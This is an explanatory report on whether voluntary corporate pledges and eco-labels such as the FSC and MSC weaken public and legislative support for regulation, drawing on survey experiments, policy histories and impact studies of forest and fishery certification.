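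### A Swiss vote on companies abroad

Swiss citizens vote directly on many laws, so a change in public opinion can decide whether a law passes. In November 2018, a team led by Thomas Bernauer, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, surveyed more than 3,000 Swiss citizens about the Responsible Business Initiative. This proposal would have required Swiss companies to respect human rights and environmental standards abroad and made them liable in Swiss courts for damage there. According to *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019), 60 per cent said they would vote for it and 18 per cent against. The researchers predicted that the yes vote would be between 50 and 55 per cent if companies took strong voluntary measures.

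*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people in which self-regulation reduced support for state intervention, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. This suggests that empty promises would not greatly weaken support for regulation, provided that people can recognise them.

In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters supported the initiative, but it failed because Swiss constitutional changes also need a majority of the cantons. The result is close to the lower end of the prediction, but it does not confirm that voluntary measures caused the initiative to lose its lead. The government and business groups had campaigned against it for months, and Parliament had prepared a milder law, with reporting duties instead of the new liability, to take effect if the initiative failed. Some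 voters may have preferred that law to either the initiative or voluntary action.

### Accusations of greenwashing

Campaigners can denounce weak promises. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested whether this restores the demand for law by surveying a representative sample of 2,112 Swiss adults. The survey covered shops that sell goods in disposable plastic and car importers, which said they were bringing in more electric vehicles. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes. A third read the same claims followed by a mock magazine article that accused the industry of greenwashing, arguing, for example, that making paper packaging uses more water and energy than making plastic.

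Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's rating of the voluntary measures' effectiveness by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them less inclined to think that protecting the environment was in the companies' interest. But it did not significantly change their support for a law to reduce disposable products or petrol and diesel cars, or for compulsory reporting. People who read both the industry's claims and the accusation favoured compulsory reporting by 0.16 points more than those who read only the claims, but this difference could be due to chance.

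Responses differed by political leaning and environmental concern, which the averages don't show. On the left, and among people who cared most about the environment, the industry's claims reduced support for government intervention, and the accusation did not raise it above its level after the neutral text. On the right, and among people who cared less about the environment, support tended to rise after the claims and rose further after the accusation. Kolcava treats these patterns as exploratory, and only some of the increases were statistically significant.

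Opposite shifts in different groups would help to explain why some surveys find no overall effect. Kim and colleagues report that support for regulation rose especially among conservatives after individual companies made commitments. If support falls from 80 to 70 per cent among half the population and rises from 40 to 50 per cent among the other half, the average stays at 60 per cent. The shifts would still affect a campaign, which would lose support among the people who give money and write to legislators and gain it among people who could supply the missing votes.

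### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in design could account for much of the disagreement. The results below are for the general public.

| Experiment | Who acts voluntarily | Scenario | Do the same people answer twice? | Change in support for law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Every company | Hypothetical | Yes | Down |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Half the companies | Hypothetical | Yes | Weaker effect |
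| Kim and colleagues, first study | Coca-Cola | Real pledges | No | None detected |
| Kim and colleagues, second study | Walmart | Real efforts | Analysed both ways | Up about 3 points, or about 5 with repeated answers |
| Kim and colleagues, replication | Every company | Hypothetical | Yes | None in the full sample |

The most obvious difference is how much of an industry a pledge covers. If only one company makes a pledge, its competitors can carry on as before, so a law could still change what they do. A law would add less if the whole industry had made the same promise, and people who then want the law less may be reasoning sensibly.

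Hypothetical wording makes that promise more convincing than a real one would be. Someone who reads that every company will use recycled plastic has no reason, within the question, to doubt this. Outside the survey, some companies would refuse to join and others would sign and do little. The experiment therefore measures how people would respond to self-regulation that worked, rather than to an announcement of it. The Swiss finding that credibility matters is consistent with this.

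Asking the same people twice can exaggerate a change. When a researcher asks about a ban, describes a voluntary scheme and immediately asks about the ban again, respondents can guess that the scheme is supposed to matter. In the Walmart study, asking people twice showed an increase of about 5 points instead of 3, so repetition seems to enlarge whatever change the information produces. Repetition does not explain why support fell in one study and rose in the other.

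The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the first. Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test with the whole industry taking part and the same people answering twice. Even among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the scenario, support fell by less than 2 points. Part of the gap may be statistical, because the largest of six effects is probably large partly by luck and is likely to be smaller when the same issue is tested again.

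People's attitudes may also have changed between the studies. By the time of the later one, companies' environmental promises were common news, so participants may have learned nothing new from another example. In that case, earlier promises could already have reduced support for law, and the experiment would not have detected this. People may also have stopped finding such promises reassuring. In Boston University's *Falling confidence that American businesses will help stop climate change, survey says*, Michelle Amazeen, who studies mass communication, attributes a loss of public trust to companies that promote their sustainability while investing mostly in harmful activities.

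The most recent evidence measures political support by donations rather than stated opinions. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that Julian Kölbel, Stefano Ramelli and their colleagues ran about a month before Switzerland's 2023 referendum on a climate law. Participants divided 1,000 Swiss francs between two real investment funds, and the researchers presented one fund as climate-friendly to some of them. Participants could then donate part of their payout to the campaign for or against the law. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026), those offered the climate-friendly fund gave no less to the campaign for the law than the other participants did. A similar experiment in Britain produced the same result, and the two together showed a small increase in support.

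Donating one's own money measures commitment better than ticking a box. However, this experiment tested whether people who have done something themselves feel excused from politics, not how they react to an industry's promise. Somebody who invests in a green fund has no particular reason to think that oil companies have reformed.

The experiments suggest that a promise by one company is unlikely to cause a large fall in public support for regulation. The fall could be larger when a whole industry acts credibly, which is also when a law would add least. The greatest risk for campaigners is a weak scheme that covers everyone and looks better than it is. *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports experiments with 1,941 Swiss respondents, who preferred joint public and private schemes with strong monitoring and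 a trigger for government intervention if the scheme proved ineffective. A campaign that accepts a voluntary scheme could guard against this risk by asking for such a trigger from the start, when the public seems willing to support it.

### Legislators may react differently from voters

A law can lose support in a legislature even if voters still want it. In *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2019) asked American state legislators to respond to a constituent's message. When the message referred to private politics, legislators of both parties were less likely to engage with the constituent. Republicans were also less likely to say they would take policy action or change their position. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators expect less credit for a change that campaigners are also seeking from companies, and may think they are less needed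 to achieve it.

This is nearly the reverse of what Dana and Nadler found among the public, where conservatives seem to be the ones won over by a company's example. Both results can hold, because a conservative voter can learn from a company's decision that a measure is practical, while a conservative legislator learns that it may come about without a vote. But the legislators were reacting to citizens' campaigning, not to a company's promise, and they were saying what they would do. A legislator who tells a researcher that a boycott makes a bill less urgent may still vote for it.

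### Promises that came when governments were considering rules

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the usual example of an industry forestalling a law. In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers launched the programme the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. The association required its members to participate, but for many years it did not require outside audits. Campaigners should worry most about programmes like this, which are both broad and hard to verify.

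Congress imposed new requirements on chemical plants both before and after the American industry association adopted Responsible Care. In 1986 it required plants to report which hazardous chemicals they stored and released. In 1990 it required them to plan for accidents and created an independent board to investigate those that happened. The main American statute on toxic substances, passed in 1976, did remain largely unchanged until 2016. Responsible Care may have helped to prevent changes to it, but Congress adopted hardly any major environmental statutes during most of that period, even in areas where the industry had no such programme.

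Germany is a clearer case of a government holding back regulation in exchange for voluntary action. In the early 1990s its government was considering an energy tax and rules requiring factories to use their waste heat. In March 1995 the main industry associations promised to cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20 per cent by 2005. In return, the government agreed to give the pledge priority over new regulation, and it shelved the tax. A year later the associations made the target firmer and accepted monitoring by an economic research institute. The pledge was probably less demanding than it sounded, because the closure of inefficient East German factories since reunification had already achieved part of the improvement.

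The German government acknowledged that it postponed the tax in exchange for the pledge, which is stronger evidence that voluntary action crowded out law than the sequence of events alone. The case still doesn't show how much difference the pledge made, because ministers might have shelved the tax anyway. A proposal for a tax across the European Union had stalled by the end of 1994, and they were reluctant to tax German industry alone. The postponement was also short, since a new coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced an energy tax in 1999. Manufacturers paid a much reduced rate, so the pledge may have both delayed the tax and softened it for the companies that had pledged.

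Voluntary promises by firms can weaken enforcement without changing the law itself. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found that regulators later inspected companies less often if they had joined this program, known as 33/50. The public might approve, since *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, NRP 73's summary of Swiss research, reports that citizens are willing to reward voluntary action with softer enforcement.

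Fewer inspections are not necessarily a loss, because the companies that joined also cut their pollution, and an agency with a fixed number of inspectors gains by sending them to dirtier plants. But a company might join to escape attention and then pollute more once the inspectors stop coming. Dana and Nadler cite work by Lyon and Maxwell suggesting that regulators may instead demand more from companies that have shown they can do better, which would give companies a reason to hide how cheaply they can comply.

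These three cases share a weakness as evidence. Companies make pledges when they expect regulation, so pledges will often come before a law even if each one makes the law less likely. Suppose a law has a 60 per cent chance of passing in industries under political threat and a 10 per cent chance in others. Companies make pledges in all the threatened industries and no others, and each pledge cuts the chance of a law to 45 per cent. An observer would find that laws follow 45 per cent of pledges but only 10 per cent of cases without one. Pledges would seem to help laws pass, even though they prevented a quarter of the laws that would otherwise have passed in the threatened industries.

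### Laws that followed private rules

In US organic farming, private standards led to law with unusually little conflict. In *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), Thomas Lyon mentions the Organic Trade Association's long and eventually successful push for federal standards for what producers can call organic. Companies that had built a market on the word had reason to stop others from using it loosely. But the law doesn't require anyone to farm organically, so the case is little evidence of whether companies would support a rule that bound an entire industry.

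The timber laws are a harder test because they apply to importers that had never made a voluntary commitment. In 2008 Congress amended the Lacey Act, a 1900 statute against wildlife trafficking, to ban trade in wood harvested illegally in its country of origin. Importers must declare the species and the country of harvest. The European Union followed in 2010 with its Timber Regulation, which took effect in 2013. It banned the sale of illegally harvested timber and required importers to assess and reduce the risk of buying any.

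Neither law accepted a certificate as proof. In the United States, a certificate may help an importer show that it took due care, but it gives no immunity. European importers could count one as evidence when assessing their risk. Both laws also required less than campaigners had demanded of Home Depot, because wood from an ancient forest is legal if the government there has permitted the logging.

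These timber import laws disprove the strongest version of the crowding-out argument, that legislatures will not regulate an industry once it has private rules. They are weaker evidence that the private rules helped, since the American forest companies that wanted protection from illegal imports would have wanted it even without certification. But certifiers had spent years working out how to trace wood from a forest to a shop, which made it easier to argue that importers could know what they were buying.

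Private action did not displace the law that campaigners had originally wanted, because governments had already declined to negotiate a forest treaty at Rio and Austria had already withdrawn its tariff when the Forest Stewardship Council held its founding assembly. Nobody can know whether governments would have returned to the subject before 2008 if they had not been able to point to certification.

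### The EU Deforestation Regulation

The European Union went much further with its 2023 Deforestation Regulation, adopted after a prominent private pledge had failed. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large manufacturers and retailers, pledged to help end net deforestation in its members' supply chains by 2020, but forests were still being cleared when the deadline passed. The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if they were produced legally and without deforestation after 2020 or recent forest degradation. A product can therefore be illegal to sell in the EU even if the producing country allowed the clearing. EY (2026) notes that governments must set maximum fines of at least 4 per cent of a company's EU turnover.

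The regulation lets a company use information from certification schemes when it assesses its risk, but the company remains responsible if the goods break the rules. It must also obtain the coordinates of the land where the goods were produced, which a label alone does not provide. These requirements avoid the mistake the European Commission made with biofuels, when it accepted weak certificates as sufficient for market access. Certifiers still have a service to sell, because a company that has to trace its cocoa to a plot of land may pay a certifier that has already mapped the farms.

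As of early December 2026, the EU's deforestation regulation has not begun to apply. It was originally due to start on 30 December 2024, but the EU has postponed it twice. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* gives the current dates as 30 December 2026 for most companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. According to LexBlog, the Commission proposed the second delay in October 2025 because of concerns about its computer system's readiness. *EU Countries Approve Another Year-Long Delay to Deforestation Regulation* (2025) also cites pressure from industry, trading partners and some member states.

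Legislators also reduced what the EU Deforestation Regulation requires. They removed printed books and newspapers from its scope, and companies further down the supply chain no longer have to file their own declarations, though the larger ones must register. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation* reports that the Commission reviewed the rules again in 2026 to simplify them, while preparing for them to apply by the end of the year.

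Dozens of major companies opposed the second delay, according to Trellis, a publication on corporate sustainability. They lost the argument to companies and governments that were not ready. Their opposition is better evidence that companies which have changed will want a law than a general statement of support would be, because they were asking for an obligation to take effect on a fixed date. Those that had already paid to trace their supplies stood to lose if competitors got another year without doing so. However, campaigners had not necessarily pressed these companies, since the regulation itself had given everyone a reason to prepare.

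## What forest and fishery labels have achieved

Campaigners who persuade a company to buy certified wood or fish leave the checking to auditors. Home Depot now relies on auditors to check wood from the riskiest regions, and European importers may use certificates as evidence, though not as proof. Certification helps forests and fisheries only if auditors require producers to do something they would not have done anyway.

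### How a forest gets FSC certification and keeps it

The Forest Stewardship Council has ten principles on matters such as legal compliance, indigenous rights, environmental impact and forests of high conservation value. Each principle has more detailed criteria, and many countries have a national standard with indicators that an auditor can check locally. Certification companies carry out the inspections, and a separate body, Assurance Services International (ASI), now accredits and monitors these companies.

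A forest manager who wants a certificate asks a certifier for a quotation and signs a contract. The certifier may first make a preliminary visit, often lasting a day. DNV's *FSC CoC Evaluation process description* (2019) strongly recommends this visit for complex organisations. At the main audit, the certifier checks the forest and its paperwork against the standard and issues a corrective action request for each failure. The manager must correct any major failures before the certifier can grant the certificate.

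The certificate lasts five years, and auditors return every year. Under Control Union's *Clients’ Assessment Manual* (2025), a certified company has three months to correct a major failure, or six in exceptional circumstances. If it misses the deadline, the certifier suspends the certificate.

Scientific Certification Systems (2012) explained in a report on one of its clients that the yearly visits cover only part of the standard because a full audit every time would be too expensive. *FSC Audit Report 2025* (2025), from the same certifier, now known as SCS, lists what its auditors checked at another forest. They reviewed the whole standard in 2023, two of its ten principles in 2024 and three others in 2025, along with a set of compulsory criteria each year. Workers' rights, for example, were fully reviewed in 2023 and 2025 but not in 2024.

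Forest managers choose and pay their certifiers, so a strict certifier risks losing business to a lenient one. Accreditation reduces this pressure. According to ASI's *FSC SCS Assessment Detail*, the certifier SCS manages about 200 forest certificates and 4,000 certificates for companies that handle wood, so losing one client would cost it far less than losing its accreditation. The same document describes an Australian company, certified since 2004, that was appealing against a major failure recorded in 2024, which shows that auditors sometimes find serious fault with long-standing clients.

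Companies between the forest and the shop must hold chain-of-custody certificates, which show that they keep track of certified material. Some labelled products also contain uncertified wood, because the FSC lets manufacturers mix in "controlled wood", which has to meet a lower standard.

FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 1,678 forest certificates and 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates, or about 40 supply-chain companies for every certified forest operation. The certified forests cover 171.4 million hectares, around 4 per cent of the world's forest area. The certified area was more than 200 million hectares in 2019, before the FSC suspended its certificates in Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

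### The industry's own labels

The rival industry labels cover more forest than the FSC. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), the American label, dates from the mid-1990s, and the PEFC from 1999. The PEFC later endorsed the SFI and is now an umbrella organization for national schemes. PEFC (2026) reports about 296 million certified hectares at the end of 2025, more than half of them in North America.

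The FSC sets minimum criteria that apply everywhere, and national standards adapt them. In the PEFC system, each national body writes its own standard, which the PEFC endorses if it meets a common benchmark. In *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (2025), Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues note that the PEFC's approach can suit local conditions better but can also produce weak rules that reflect what the industry already does. They also find the FSC stricter about the independence of auditors.

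Competition with the FSC pushed the industry labels to become stricter, but it also limits how far the FSC can raise its own requirements, because a company that finds them too demanding can switch to an industry label. The rivalry matters less where forest owners hold both certificates, because they have to meet the stricter rule on each point. Many owners in Britain hold both, according to the UK government's *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes*.

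Stricter rules do not necessarily lead to better forests. Dröge and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Villalobos and others (2018) that compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones and found that neither label reduced forest degradation. That may be because Swedish forestry law and industry practice already covered much of what the auditors checked.

About 85 per cent of the certified area under both systems is in Europe and North America, although campaigners founded the FSC mainly out of concern for tropical forests. The label has spread fastest where forests were in least danger, because audits are expensive for tropical producers and weak government makes the standard harder to meet.

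### Why certified forests would look better anyway

The same problem arises within a country. Producers who already manage their forests well have the least to change, so they are more likely to apply. Suppose well-run forests lose 0.2 per cent of their trees a year and badly run ones lose 1 per cent. If only the well-run forests apply and certification changes nothing, certified forests will still have a loss rate 80 per cent lower than the others. An evaluation has to estimate the counterfactual, which is how much the certified forests would have lost without the certificate.

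In Mexico, early supporters of the FSC deliberately concentrated on communities that already managed their forests well and avoided places with serious illegal logging or deforestation, according to *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015).

Corrective action requests offer some evidence of how much auditors ask producers to change. In an earlier study, Blackman and other colleagues examined more than 1,000 requests issued to 35 Mexican forest operations and found that most concerned minor points of procedure. Newsom and Hewitt (2005), by contrast, studied 129 operations in 21 countries and found that most requests required real changes on the ground. Neither result shows what happened to the forest afterwards. A manager asked to map streams may use the map to avoid damaging them, or may file it and go on logging as before.

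### Clearing in Mexico and Indonesia

Blackman and colleagues then measured clearing directly, using annual satellite images from 2001 to 2012. Their data covered 3,010 Mexican forest operations, 64 of which were certified at some point. They compared each operation's clearing in certified years with its clearing in other years, after allowing for changes that affected all operations at once. This removes the effect of fixed differences between operations, such as a remote location or a competent manager. In one version, they also limited the comparison group to uncertified operations that resembled the certified ones in size, terrain and distance from cities.

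Blackman and colleagues found no sign that certification reduced forest clearing. They estimated slightly more clearing in certified years, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also looked for effects in the two years before certification, in different regions and in forests where loggers selected individual trees, and found none. The version they published in 2018 reached the same conclusion.

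However, these operations were clearing only about one hectare in 900 each year, which left little for certification to prevent. The margin of error in the matched comparison includes a reduction in deforestation of about a quarter. The study is good evidence against a large effect on deforestation in Mexico, but does not show that there was none. It also provides no evidence about wildlife, working conditions or damage from logging that leaves the forest standing.

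In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) estimate that certification reduced deforestation in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. They compared 67 villages that overlapped certified logging concessions with 33 villages in uncertified ones, matched on features such as poverty, slope and distance from markets, and looked at how forest loss changed after 2006, when most of the certificates began.

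The share of villages reporting air pollution also fell by 31 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the share with respiratory infections fell by 32. The number of forest fires did not change significantly. Gaps inside the forest grew by nearly 4 square kilometres per village, probably because of selective logging. Certification may therefore have preserved forest cover while loggers opened up more of the canopy.

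The deforestation result is fairly weak. If certification had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large almost one time in ten. The 67 villages also belonged to only four concessions, so one or two unusually good companies could account for much of the result.

A further weakness is that Miteva and colleagues compare the change in forest cover from 2000 to 2006 with the change from 2006 to 2008 without adjusting for the first period being three times as long. Suppose certified villages lost 2 points of forest cover every year and the others lost 1. The loss in certified villages would fall by 8 points, from 12 in the first period to 4 in the second, while the loss in the others would fall by 4, from 6 to 2. The calculation would credit certification with preventing a loss of 4 points, although the yearly rates of loss had not changed. The published averages don't show whether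 this happened in Kalimantan. But Rana and Sills (2018), using a different method, also found some reduction in forest loss in Indonesia.

Certification has had small effects on forest clearing in most other places where researchers have made careful comparisons. Dröge and colleagues cite studies that found reductions of 0.1 per cent in Peru and 0.03 per cent in Cameroon, each in only one of the regions examined. In Chile, Heilmayr and Lambin found a larger effect, with FSC certification reducing the conversion of natural forest to plantations by 13 per cent. Chilean timber companies were clearing that forest themselves, so rules that applied to the companies could stop it. Certification has less influence where farmers or illegal loggers do the clearing, as the Indonesian company Inhutani I found when it tried to qualify.

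### Wildlife in Central African logging forests

The strongest evidence in favour of the FSC concerns wild animals in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. Logging companies there take only selected trees, but hunters use their roads to reach forest that was once remote. The FSC requires companies to limit this hunting, so certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide their workers with other meat and send out patrols.

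Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, paired seven certified concessions with seven nearby uncertified ones that were similar in elevation and in distance from roads, rivers, villages and protected areas. They set up automatic cameras at 474 places and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The difference depended on the animals' size:

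| Body weight | Encounters in certified concessions, relative to uncertified ones |
| --- | --- |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |

This pattern suggests that less hunting was responsible, because hunters prefer larger animals, which take longer to recover. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting, such as snares and cartridges, in the certified concessions. Forest elephants, which are critically endangered, appeared 2.5 times as often there as in uncertified concessions.

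Unlike Blackman and Miteva, Zwerts and colleagues had no measurements from before certification. The certified companies might already have controlled hunting better than the uncertified ones, and pairing concessions by location cannot rule this out. One certified company also refused access. If it refused because its record was worse, the certified companies in the study may look better than certified companies as a whole.

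Elephants complicate the result in another way, because a single animal may range across several concessions. Suppose 100 elephants are spread evenly over two concessions, and 20 move to the certified one because it is safer. The cameras would record 70 there, more than twice the 30 next door, although the total is still 100. The move would benefit the elephants if it saved them from poachers, but the difference between the concessions would overstate the gain in numbers. This matters less for smaller animals that stay in one place.

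Even so, the differences are large and consistent across the three heaviest groups, and they match the specific measures that auditors check. It is more plausible that certification helped than that the seven pairs of concessions differed this way by chance. The researchers could not separate the effects of road closures, patrols and other measures, so a government that required the same measures by law might get the same result without a label.

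### Recent reviews of forest certification

There are still few good studies of how certification affects forests. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) found only five studies in developing countries that could separate the effect of certification from other causes, one of them about coffee rather than timber. Two reported less deforestation, two found no significant effect, and the fifth, by Rana and Sills, found different results in different countries. The studies measured outcomes too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average.

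Dröge and colleagues compared certification with forest loss in 122 countries from 2005 to 2019. Countries with more certified forest did not lose less forest, and the FSC did no better than the PEFC. Some earlier studies found that the FSC did better, but they used government statistics, which can count a clear-cut area as forest if the owner intends to replant it. Satellite data record the felled trees as a loss.

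However, national figures are a poor way to detect a label's effect. If certification covered 5 per cent of a country's forest and halved clearing there, national clearing would fall by only about 2.5 per cent, assuming clearing had been evenly spread beforehand. A change in farm prices could easily hide that. The study does show that voluntary certification, at its present scale, is not stopping deforestation.

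Reviews of certification's effects on wildlife are somewhat more favourable. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias, 2024) combined results from 57 studies and found more plant species in certified areas, while the effect on mammals depended on the species. *Beyond unit-level certification*, a 2026 paper on farming and logging in the tropics, still describes direct evidence of biodiversity benefits as sparse, but cites the Central African camera study as a clear example.

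The FSC seems to work best on things a logging company controls, such as its roads, its workers and its own plans to convert forest. There is little evidence that it does much to reduce deforestation outside the company's control. Campaigners who want to protect a forest from farmers need other methods, though a label may still make logging less harmful.

### How a fishery gets the MSC label

The Marine Stewardship Council certifies fisheries in much the same way, but it scores them. Its standard has three principles: the fish stock must be healthy, the fishing must do limited harm to the rest of the ocean, and the fishery must be well managed. An association of fishing companies usually applies on behalf of its members' boats, and it hires and pays an accredited certifier.

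The certifier's experts score the fishery on more than two dozen indicators. A score of 60 is the lowest acceptable, 80 represents good practice and 100 is close to ideal. The fishery fails if any score is below 60 or if its average under any principle is below 80. For each indicator that scores between 60 and 80, the fishery must accept a condition, which is a commitment to reach 80 by a deadline. A fishery with equally weighted scores of 65, 80 and 95 under one principle would average 80 and pass with one condition.

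Conditions on a certificate let the MSC use the label as an incentive to improve, since a fishery that had to be excellent before certification would have nothing left to gain from improving. But shoppers may then buy labelled fish from a fishery with a known weakness that may take years to correct. The certificate lasts five years, with regular checks on progress.

Interested parties can object before the certifier issues a certificate. An independent adjudicator then considers whether the certifier's scores were reasonable, and may send them back for reconsideration. The adjudicator does not rescore the fishery, so it is not enough for an objector to show that another expert would have given a lower score.

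The MSC does not charge fisheries for the assessment, but it earns most of its income from companies that put its logo on their products. It therefore has a financial interest in having plenty of certified fish on sale, as well as in keeping the label credible.

The number of fisheries in MSC's programme rose from 738 to 789 in the latest year, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26*, but their share of the world's wild marine catch fell from 20.6 to 19.5 per cent. These figures overstate how much fish is certified, because MSC's *Annual report 2025 summary* also counts fisheries that are still in assessment or have had their certificates suspended. Coverage is much higher for some fish, at 72 per cent of commercial whitefish, such as cod and haddock, and 62 per cent of tuna, according to MSC's *Annual report 2026 summary*.

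### The condition of certified fish stocks

Certified fish stocks are healthier on average than uncertified ones. In *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (2012), Nicolás Gutiérrez and colleagues, several of whom worked for the MSC, compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. They found that 74 per cent of the certified stocks were above the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, against 44 per cent of the others. Over ten years, certified stocks had grown by 46 per cent on average and uncertified ones by 9 per cent.

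That growth is weak evidence that the label helped, because many certificates were only a few years old and much of the growth came before them. The researchers also looked at fisheries that decided not to apply after a confidential preliminary assessment. These were fishing at 92 per cent of the maximum sustainable rate, compared with 67 per cent for certified fisheries. Fisheries with less to fix were evidently more likely to continue. The label therefore gave shoppers accurate information about the fish, but it may mostly have rewarded management that was already good.

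Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss were much more critical in *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, published in the same year. They judged that 31 per cent of MSC-certified stocks with enough data were overfished and still being fished too heavily to recover. The MSC disputed their definition of overfished. Froese and Proelss counted any stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, but even a well-managed stock fluctuates above and below that size. Many fishery agencies call a stock overfished only when it falls much further.

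The two findings about stock size are closer than one might expect from the arguments over them. Even by Gutiérrez and colleagues' count, about a quarter of certified stocks were below the line, since 74 per cent were above it. Froese and Proelss's criticism of continued heavy fishing is more serious, because a small stock can recover only if boats catch less of it.

Formal objections have rarely stopped a fishery from receiving Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) certification. Claire Christian and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, counted 19 objections, of which only one prevented certification. They concluded that the MSC's principles were too lenient and left certifiers too much discretion, but they were not neutral, since some of them belonged to groups that had made objections. The low success rate could also mean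 that certifiers had withheld certificates from the worst fisheries before anyone objected, or that objectors won stricter conditions without winning the case. Still, it suggests that outside groups cannot rely on the procedure to overturn a certifier's judgement.

### Mackerel and the governments that could not agree

Fishers of north-east Atlantic mackerel need governments to act before they can meet a private standard. The fish swim through the waters of several countries, and each government sets a quota for its own boats. Scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advise on a safe total catch, but the governments have to agree how to divide it.

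Around 2010, as more mackerel spread into Icelandic and Faroese waters, Iceland and the Faroe Islands began to claim much larger quotas, and the other countries did not reduce theirs enough to compensate. According to MSC's *Mackerel certificates suspended by certifiers*, certified fisheries learned in July 2010 that they would lose the label unless the total catch, including that of fleets that had never been certified, came back under international control by the end of 2011. The governments did not reach an agreement, so the certifiers suspended the certificates. The fishing companies had tried to help negotiate a deal but had no power to sign one.

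The fisheries later regained their certificates but lost them again for a similar reason. In September 2018, ICES warned that the stock had fallen below a sustainable level, and after an accelerated audit the certifiers suspended the certificates on 2 March 2019. Scottish fishing companies were among those that called the announcement unnecessary, according to SeafoodNews' *MSC Suspends all North East Atlantic Mackerel Certificates*.

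The companies' argument soon grew stronger, because ICES revised its estimate and put the stock above the sustainable level. But MSC reported that the auditors kept the suspension because the governments still had no quota agreement or long-term plan. The stock could meet the first principle even though its management failed the third. The auditors' caution proved justified, because by October 2025 the stock was below its critical threshold and ICES advised cutting catches by 77 per cent for 2026.

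The herring and blue whiting fisheries in the same waters followed a similar course. In 2015, certifiers gave them five years to meet a condition of certification. The governments again failed to agree on quota shares, and Saving Seafood reports that the fisheries lost their certificates for making too little progress. MSC's *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need* acknowledges that fishers cannot earn the label, whatever their own efforts, unless governments manage the stock effectively.

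The label gave governments too little reason to settle. According to MSC's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, catches exceeded the scientific advice by an average of 39 per cent over 15 years, or 139 tonnes landed for every 100 advised. Returning to the advised level would have meant catching 28 per cent less, and the price would have had to rise by 39 per cent to keep boats' income the same that year. Few buyers would pay that much more for a label. Governments would also have gained a healthier stock later, but a country that cut its quota alone could not stop its neighbours from catching the fish it left.

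In October 2025, the North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which represents more than 50 retailers, suppliers and food service companies, called on governments to share out the mackerel quotas, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. A regional meeting that autumn ended without an agreement on mackerel. The companies had moved from choosing what to buy to lobbying for a treaty, as campaigners hope brand-sensitive firms will. But refusing to buy mackerel is a weak threat if other markets will take it.

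Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed on a total mackerel catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. This was a sharp cut, but still about 70 per cent more than the roughly 174,000 tonnes ICES had advised. The European Union, whose boats also catch mackerel, was not a party to the agreement. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* leaves a comprehensive division of the quota to later talks.

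## What reduced deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon between 2004 and 2012

Annual forest loss in Brazil's Amazon region fell by 84 per cent, from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,500 in 2012. Forest labels have done little to stop farmers from clearing land, and this decline had other causes. The federal government tightened enforcement in those years, and campaigners won promises from the companies that bought the region's soy and beef. Researchers have since tried to estimate how much each contributed.

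The figures come from INPE, Brazil's space research institute, which has mapped clearing from satellite images since 1988. Its reporting years run from August to July. INPE counts only land that has lost nearly all its tropical forest, so the total excludes forest that loggers have thinned or fires have damaged. It also excludes regrowth that is cleared again, because INPE counts each area only once.

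Most of the clearing was illegal, as Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) explain in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*. More than half of the Amazon's 4.2 million square kilometres lies in reserves and indigenous lands, where the law forbids nearly all clearing. Another 700,000 square kilometres is public land that the government has not assigned to any use, where clearing is always illegal. Private owners and settlers hold the rest and must keep forest on 80 per cent of their property, but many do not. People often clear public forest to claim the land. Federal law applied to all of the cleared area, but soy buyers had direct influence over only a small part of it, since pasture now occupies 63 per cent and crops only 6 per cent.

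### What changed, and when

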